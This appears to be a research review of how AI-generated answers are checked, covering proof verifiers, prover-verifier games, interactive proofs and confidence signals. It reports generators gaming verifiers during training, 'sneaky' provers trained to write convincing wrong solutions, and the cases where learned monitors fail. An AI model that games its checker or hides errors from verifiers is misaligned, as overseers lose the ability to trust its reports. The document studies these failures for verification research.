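| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended version of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 625 Erdős problems that Aletheia either declined or got wrong, it declined 488, or 78%. This is similar to its rate on First Proof, where version A declined 67% of the problems it did not solve and version B declined 80%, although those figures rest on only ten problems. Aletheia's accepted answers were much less reliable on the Erdős problems mainly because it could solve a far smaller share of them, so the verifier had many more chances to let a wrong solution through. The single-check calculation in the first section showed the same pattern.

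The 50 unintended solutions had different causes. Some problems contained mistakes, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers, that made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that the system tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it wasn't the intended one. Most of these solutions were valid proofs of the wrong statement, so a proof checker would not have helped.

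Even the 13 good solutions were modest. Eight of the problems had already been solved in the literature. The team first counted the other five solutions as new, then reduced the number to four. Searching the literature took the experts longer than checking the mathematics. Feng and colleagues concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. AI systems have since settled much harder problems, as the section on Lean described, but most of the solutions the verifier accepted in this early work were wrong.

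### Trying again until the verifier accepts

A system that keeps trying until its verifier accepts an answer will answer more questions, but if the attempts are independent, the accepted answers are no more reliable than those accepted on a first attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why this limits what extra computation can achieve.

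As before, let the generator be right with probability *p*, and let the verifier accept a share *a* of right answers and *f* of wrong ones. It accepts any given attempt with probability *q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*. For the first acceptance to come on attempt *k* and be right, the verifier must reject *k* − 1 attempts and then accept a right one, which has probability (1 − *q*)^(*k*−1) × *pa*. Adding this up over *n* attempts gives

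chance of returning a right answer = (*pa*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*).

The last factor is the chance of returning any answer at all. Dividing by it cancels *n* and leaves *pa*/*q*, the reliability of an answer accepted after one check.

The table below applies this to 100 hard questions from the earlier example, where the generator is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

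| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share of returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 18 | 35% |
| 3 | 21 | 41 | 35% |
| 10 | 33 | 63 | 35% |

When some questions are harder than others, allowing more attempts at each question makes the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. With one attempt each, about 72% of the accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and only 61% of those answers are right. Easy questions tend to get an accepted answer early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where errors are more common.

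Stroebl and colleagues observed this in programming. They used the standard tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, a program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

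The researchers also found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computation. If errors are harmful enough, the best number is zero. These models are old, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

This finding is compatible with the evidence in the first section that verifiers more often accept wrong answers from stronger generators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is high for weak models partly because they produce so many wrong answers. The earlier studies instead measured how often the verifier accepts an answer that is wrong. A stronger model can make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot.

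Aletheia's attempts are not independent, because the reviser uses the verifier's criticisms. Revision can improve later attempts, so the ceiling does not strictly apply. It can also remove the faults that the verifier detects, so that only undetected ones remain.

Checking one proof many times, as DeepSeek does, can raise reliability. If the verifier in the example checks each hard answer three times and accepts only those that pass every time, it accepts about 86% of the right answers and, if its errors are independent, only 0.8% of the wrong ones. About 92% of the accepted answers are then right, compared with 35% after one check. But if 5% of the wrong answers contain a fault that the verifier always misses, and it still accepts 20% of all wrong answers on one check, only about 64% of the answers accepted after three checks are right. The verifier would still accept that 5% after any number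 of further checks.

### How training can exploit a verifier

Training a generator against a verifier can make the errors that the verifier misses more common. The reward depends on whether the verifier accepts a proof, so a wrong proof that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Training then makes the generator more likely to write similar proofs, whether or not it represents this as cheating.

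Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct proofs and only 2% of ordinary wrong ones, and a generator solves 30% of its problems. About 30% of its proofs pass. Suppose also that a wrong proof passes 60% of the time if it dismisses the hardest step as "a well-known result". The generator can double its reward by writing all its proofs that way. The verifier would be unchanged, but its false acceptance rate on this generator's work would rise from 2% to 60%, so a rate measured before training would no longer apply.

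Aletheia has produced proofs of this kind. One relied on a "classical result" about prime factors and cited a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain the result. Feng and colleagues found that training the model to search the web greatly reduced invented references, but the errors that remained were subtler ones like this. It is unclear whether training against a verifier caused them. DeepSeek's grading rules guard against such errors by withholding full marks from any proof that relies on a cited result without also proving it. That works for contests, but mathematicians could hardly reprove every earlier theorem that a research paper depends on.

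Shao and colleagues also retrained the verifier as the generator improved, using new proofs that were hard to judge. This helps with faults that the verifier finds in some of its many attempts. But if it never finds a fault, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns from that label. People therefore still need to grade some of the generator's latest proofs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes.

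### Why different models can miss the same error

A verifier from another company is trained separately from the generator, but often on much of the same published text. If that text rarely discusses a particular mistake, both models may overlook it.

In Problem 7 of First Proof, for example, Aletheia's verifier accepted Version A's argument despite a fatal flaw. The argument needed a number called the Euler characteristic of a geometric space to be even whenever a certain kind of symmetry swaps the space's points in pairs. This is true if the space is finite in a suitable sense, but the argument did not establish that it was. The additional filter classified the argument as fixable and produced a revised version, which still had the flaw.

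*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the same proof as a difficult case for a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model has trouble producing a precise refutation because counterexamples are scarce on the web and outside what it has learned. A harmless assumption that specialists in the area leave unstated can also distract the checker. To test whether it could find the real error, the researchers stated the assumption explicitly and removed the second half of the proof, which contained later mistakes.

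Adding judges can make shared errors worse. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a wrong proof. If the judges vote independently and the majority decides, three judges accept the proof 65% of the time and nine accept it 73% of the time. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps only when the typical judge is more often right than wrong about that proof. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns against assuming that a majority vote converges on the truth.

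### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct. Other judgements, such as which research project is worth doing, have no such standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% on judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored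 the proposals at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with one researcher's opinion, not how often a judgement is correct. The human figure is approximate because, for each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from those of two researchers who had not discussed it with the first. Counting only the 50 pairs in which the same second researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%.

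Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs.

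Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would probably still have scored about 60%. Fable 5's results are some evidence that it was doing more than guessing, because when it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60% in the standard test and from 46% to 58% in a harder version that showed it one proposal at a time.

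Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, but its results show no clear sign of the rapid progress that models have made in mathematics, where a proof checker or an expert can determine which answers are right.

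## Training a model to give answers that a weaker model can check

DeepSeek and Google improved proof checking by building better verifiers. Another approach is to train the generator to write answers that are easier to check. This matters most when the generator is much more capable than the verifier or the person relying on the answer, because even a correct answer can be impossible for them to follow. Researchers in this area call the generator a *prover* and the main training method a *prover-verifier game*.

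### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced the game with small neural networks and yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. When the correct answer is "yes", both networks benefit from an honest message. When it is "no", the prover earns a reward only if it misleads the verifier, so the verifier has to learn which messages are reliable.

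In one task, a verifier had to decide whether the single plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares was a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, but the prover saw all of it and could suggest where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was the right colour. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the most similar patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

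The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to deceive it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When an optimiser searched directly for the most misleading message, the verifier rejected about 99% of false claims. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, was never penalised in training for believing the prover, and it accepted every false claim.

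The order in which the networks commit to a strategy also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended if the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the question and the prover then responds to that rule. The verifier's best choice is a rule that no prover can exploit. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn how the prover's messages relate to the truth, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a rule, it can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, without learning to check anything. In practice, the researchers alternated between training the two networks, which does not guarantee a reliable rule.

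### School mathematics at OpenAI

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and their main verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the prover, which they instructed to play either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The prover was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly when it was helpful, and for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly when it was sneaky. The researchers added both kinds of solution to the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round was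 less likely to work in the next.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the tricks changed. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution set the problem up correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, the sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a judge can find the error only by checking the solution against the question.

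A verifier could also succeed by recognising the sneaky role's style instead of its errors. In the first round, a very small classifier learned to tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. In the last round, its AUROC stayed near 0.5, the level of random guessing, so the two styles had become hard to distinguish. Under a different reward, the styles remained easy to distinguish, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

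The method also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poor training settings might also explain the result.

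To find out whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and hard to follow, and OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. With the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged solutions from later rounds of training faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions as well as those of the starting model, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The training used no human feedback on clarity, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people.

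The evidence about deceiving people is weaker. Judges became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from later rounds, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model given different instructions, so training for checkability also produced a model that could write convincing errors on request.

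### Separating the solver from the translator

According to OpenAI, using the game to make answers checkable achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that it might be partly avoidable, because their prover had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier had to read.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the job between two models. Kim and Lee first trained a *solver* only for correctness and froze it. They then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator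 were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2 1.5B.

| Model | Right answers on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which largely explains the nearly equal accuracy. Whether the translations are easier to check is less clear. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they did not test the translations on people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have scored only 22.3% partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

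A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time. In the game's ideal outcome, the verifier rejects all of these wrong answers, but the training reward did little to encourage this. When the solver was wrong, a translation lost 2 points if the verifier scored it below average, but at most about 1.7 if the verifier scored it above average. The translator therefore lost fewer points by making a wrong answer look fairly convincing.

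### Models that prove their answers

Experiments can show only that a learned verifier resists the attacks researchers have tried. An *interactive proof*, an idea from 1980s computer science, gives a guarantee against every possible attack. For example, suppose a taster claims that two colas taste different, and a sceptic cannot tell them apart. The sceptic secretly tosses a coin to decide which cola to pour, and asks the taster to name it. They repeat this ten times. A taster who can tell the colas apart will be right every time, while one who is guessing has a less than 0.1% chance of getting all ten right. The sceptic can therefore test a claim they could not judge directly.

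Repeating the test works because each question depends on a new random choice that the taster cannot predict. Having a learned verifier reread an answer does not give the same protection, because the verifier may miss the same fault every time.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to act as a prover that must convince a verifier, a program that people write and analyse in advance. The verifier is sound, meaning that for every question, whatever the prover does, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer stays below a known limit. A benchmark score gives no such guarantee about individual questions, because a model that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about the one being asked. The verifier is also complete, meaning that some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer.

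Training does not guarantee that the model will be that honest prover. Researchers can only measure how often it gives an answer and proves it across a set of questions. An answer may still be right if its proof fails.

The paper's example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and sends the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model answered 1, which also divides both numbers, it could not find a proof, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

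Amit and colleagues trained a tiny language model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. After ordinary training, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time, but with no proof. After training on examples of valid proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Rewarding it when the verifier accepted its proof raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%, but this run took more than a month. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best, with 98.6% of answers right and 96.0% proved. On this simple task, that model was only about one percentage point less accurate than the one that gave no proofs. Each new task currently needs its own trained model.

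### Which questions have such a proof

In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows modestly (polynomially) with the size of the problem. These problems include puzzles such as sudoku and some questions about which player can force a win in a game. However, the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. Researchers have found interactive proofs with an efficient prover for a narrower range of problems.

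All these problems have an exact definition of a right answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study calculations that also depend on human judgements or a large database. No efficient method can cover every such calculation, because the result can depend on every judgement, and the verifier would then have to check them all. But they give methods for "robust" calculations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements are wrong. The prover shows that it combined the judgements correctly, and the verifier checks a sample of them with a person.

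One example is a long legal contract. Suppose it has 1,000 clauses and a lawyer checks 100 at random. If 50 clauses are faulty, the chance that the lawyer misses all of them is less than 1%. If only one is faulty, the lawyer will miss it 90% of the time. Spot checks therefore work when a few bad clauses are tolerable, but not when one could make the whole contract worthless.

### When neither model knows the answer

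Neither model needs the answer in advance when someone uses the finished system, but the prover must find an answer and the verifier must be able to check it. A self-proving model could receive two numbers whose greatest common divisor nobody has ever calculated, and any answer the verifier accepted would still be right. If the model could not find the answer, the verifier would reject its output, and the system could abstain.

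A learned verifier provides much less protection. A prover that cannot solve a problem will usually still write a solution, and its training has made its writing more convincing. Kim and Lee, like Kirchner and colleagues, also used known answers to decide which solutions to reward. Without known answers, developers could reward the prover only for convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward, and in early rounds the prover eventually learned to write solutions that scored highly but were right less than 20% of the time. They still used known answers to retrain the verifier in that experiment.

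Developers could instead train both models on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to open questions. Kirchner and colleagues consider this plausible if the training covers many subjects, but they used only one set of problems and did not test whether the skill carries over. Errors in new research may also look very different from errors in school mathematics, so success on problems with known answers would be weak evidence that the method works on open questions.

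A person can sometimes check parts of an answer that they could not have produced. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a checking procedure that allows for human mistakes. The person questions the model about a claim, one detail at a time, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. This procedure keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, however the model behaves, but only if one knows how often a check can miss a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake.

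More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, they will get all 30 checks right only about 55% of the time, so a true claim could be rejected up to about 45% of the time even if the model answers every question well. For many open questions, nobody knows how often a check would miss an error, so the guarantee against false claims does not apply.

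Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on very hard exam questions, with a second language model in place of the person. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. But when the prover tried to answer correctly, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

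## Can a model's own signals reveal its errors?

For many questions, there is no proof checker, set of written rules or better-informed second model to check the answer, so any warning of an error must come from the model that wrote it. Researchers have tried asking the model about its answer, comparing several of its answers to the same question, and examining its internal activity. Each method detects some errors, but none reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

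### Asking whether an answer is true

The most direct method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. After the model answered a question, they showed it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "A" is called P(True).

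With no worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs. For example, "James Monroe" looks less convincing as the third US president next to two attempts that give Thomas Jefferson. Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are among the harder ones for it to spot.

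Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If, for example, 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC of the models' predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

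| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. Arithmetic may be a special case because long sums are visibly hard. A score can be accurate there by estimating the question's difficulty, without any information about the particular model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the score reflected more than general difficulty.

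Training on human ratings made the models' probabilities too extreme. Flattening all the probabilities by the same amount largely restored calibration, but it cannot improve discrimination because it leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

P(True) is useful only if a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Davidson and colleagues studied how this difference arises by inventing 150 facts that no model could have seen. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten different sentences and trained eight open models on them. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was correct.

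For a time, the models judged proposed answers about the facts well above chance but almost never gave the right answer themselves. The usual measure of training progress fell steadily throughout, so developers could not use it to tell which facts the models could recognise but not recall.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off well above recall, especially in the larger models. Asking a model to check its answer may therefore help most with facts that it has partly learned or partly forgotten.

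The researchers also replaced the cure in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models then named only the new cure, but when asked about each cure separately, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old cure was wrong, and real news reports rarely include such corrections either. A model in this state could name the current holder of an office, yet agree with a user who suggests the previous one.

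Commercial models show a weaker form of this error. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a given position in the American music charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position the week before or after than at rejecting another top-ten song. More reasoning did not close the gap between recall and recognition, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

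The invented facts appeared in short, clear sentences, and the models learned them after their main training. Facts scattered through ordinary text may take longer to learn, but the results for commercial models suggest that the same stages occur.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that lacks a fact may give a different answer each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer a *confabulation* if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run could easily produce a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a different form.

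Their method draws ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Comparing the exact words would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A language model therefore checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and puts them in the same group if so. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

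semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A *nat* is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A system could decline to answer, or look the answer up, when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

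The score doesn't depend on which group is right. If seven answers said Sydney and two said Canberra, it would still be 0.80. If all ten said Sydney, the only share would be 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the score would be zero, the same as if all ten had correctly said Canberra.

Across six open models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. It also needs no labelled examples, so it does not depend on new questions resembling old ones. But it requires ten extra answers and many comparisons, and it can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

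Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ simply by covering different parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. A language model turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The variation in these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

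Semantic entropy is not designed to catch errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, even if the answers are wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that this happened in 39% of hallucinations on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on financial summaries, the lowest and highest shares it measured.

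Token probabilities can still indicate some uncertainty when a model's repeated answers all have the same meaning. In six of the seven datasets, this token-level uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the consistent hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer. A useless signal would give about 50%, so token probabilities helped very little in some datasets.

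### Examining the network's activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is right. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it takes very little compute to run.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several probes, including one type that estimates semantic entropy without sampling repeated answers and another that checks long answers. The review also cites evidence that activations can indicate that a question has no answer even when the model invents one and gives the reader no warning.

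Probes often work poorly on types of question they were not trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict whether answers were right, and its average AUROC was only 0.687. It did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also has the same main weakness as that measure, because it learns to give consistent wrong answers a low entropy score.

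In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler patterns. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing well enough to recall facts about it. Changing the strength of these patterns could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it did not know.

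*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and allow the model to answer. An unfamiliar name does not activate them, so the model declines.

This mechanism detects whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the requested fact. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, can be familiar enough to stop the model from refusing even when it lacks the fact, and it may then invent an answer. A name can also be familiar when the model has a fact about it wrong. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small Google model working in Arabic confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai while its recognition features worked as usual.

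### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

A confidence signal that researchers can measure does not necessarily affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four answers to each question. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its choice, after using separate questions to improve the calibration of these probabilities. They then repeated the questions and added a fifth option to decline to answer.

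| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% |
| Could decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's general difficulty, its subject or how easily Wikipedia supplied relevant text.

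These results show a correlation. To test for a cause, the researchers needed to change a model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They calculated the average difference in activations between questions Gemma answered with high confidence and questions it answered with low confidence. Gemma had answered all of these correctly, so the difference did not simply reflect right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracted it. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

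The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only when its confidence exceeded a stated level. It declined more often as the level rose, but was far too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than about 46% confident, it declined about half of the questions on which its measured confidence was 80%.

Confidence therefore influences whether these models answer, but declining was an inefficient way to remove errors because it also removed many right answers. When GPT-4o could decline, it gave less than half as many right answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about five percentage points. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 59.2% despite the large change in how often it declined. A probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered had an AUROC of only 0.59 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

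GPT-4o may have had a better signal of its errors than its decisions to answer or decline suggest. On the separate questions used for calibration, its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure also held in the main test, a program that kept the answers with the highest probabilities would have done much better than GPT-4o's own choices. One reason may be that the confidence a model stated in words also predicted when it declined, and stated confidence was worse than answer probabilities at identifying right answers. Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they analysed.

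### Why good calibration is not enough

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% has perfect calibration but no discrimination (see the first section). Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it must either give all its answers or withhold them all. Yona and colleagues argue that this is why well-calibrated models still hallucinate.

Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on claims in biographies.

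Their simulation, introduced in the first section, estimates how many right answers are lost this way. It used 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The researchers drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, so right answers tended to score higher, but many wrong ones scored just as high. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The table gives their results per 100 questions. In the last three rows, the model withholds its least confident answers until only five errors remain.

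| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no declining | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | about 28% |
| 0.95 | more than 71 | 5 | fewer than 24 | under 5% |

The loss becomes negligible only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues say no published method comes close to that on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

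The 5% error target in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model gives 41 answers per 100 questions and 5 are wrong, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are still errors. Reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would require the model to withhold far more right answers, about 97% of them, as implied by the distributions in the paper's appendix. This figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at the highest confidence levels, so a real model could do considerably better or worse.

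AUROC alone also does not determine how many right answers a system loses at a given error rate. Two scores can have the same AUROC while one is much better at finding a small group of very reliable answers. The paper therefore recommends that researchers plot this loss at every error rate.

The simulation shows the effect of weak discrimination, but it does not show that discrimination must stay weak. The trained score in Kadavath and colleagues' study reached 0.987 on arithmetic, so discrimination can be strong on some tasks. The three studies that Yona and colleagues single out for factual questions tested GPT-4o mini and older models, and newer models may do better.

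Yona and colleagues also point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while models that declined more often gave fewer right answers. None combined many right answers with very few errors. These results fit their argument but do not measure the best signal inside each model, because developers may have chosen to make their models answer more often.

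Some researchers think that networks contain a reliable indication of truth, and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues are sceptical that such an indication exists for every obscure fact. They note that probes perform poorly on new kinds of questions and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. A better probe might recover facts that a model has stored but does not use, but it is unlikely to help if the model learned only a false version of a fact, because the network may then contain no trace of the true one.

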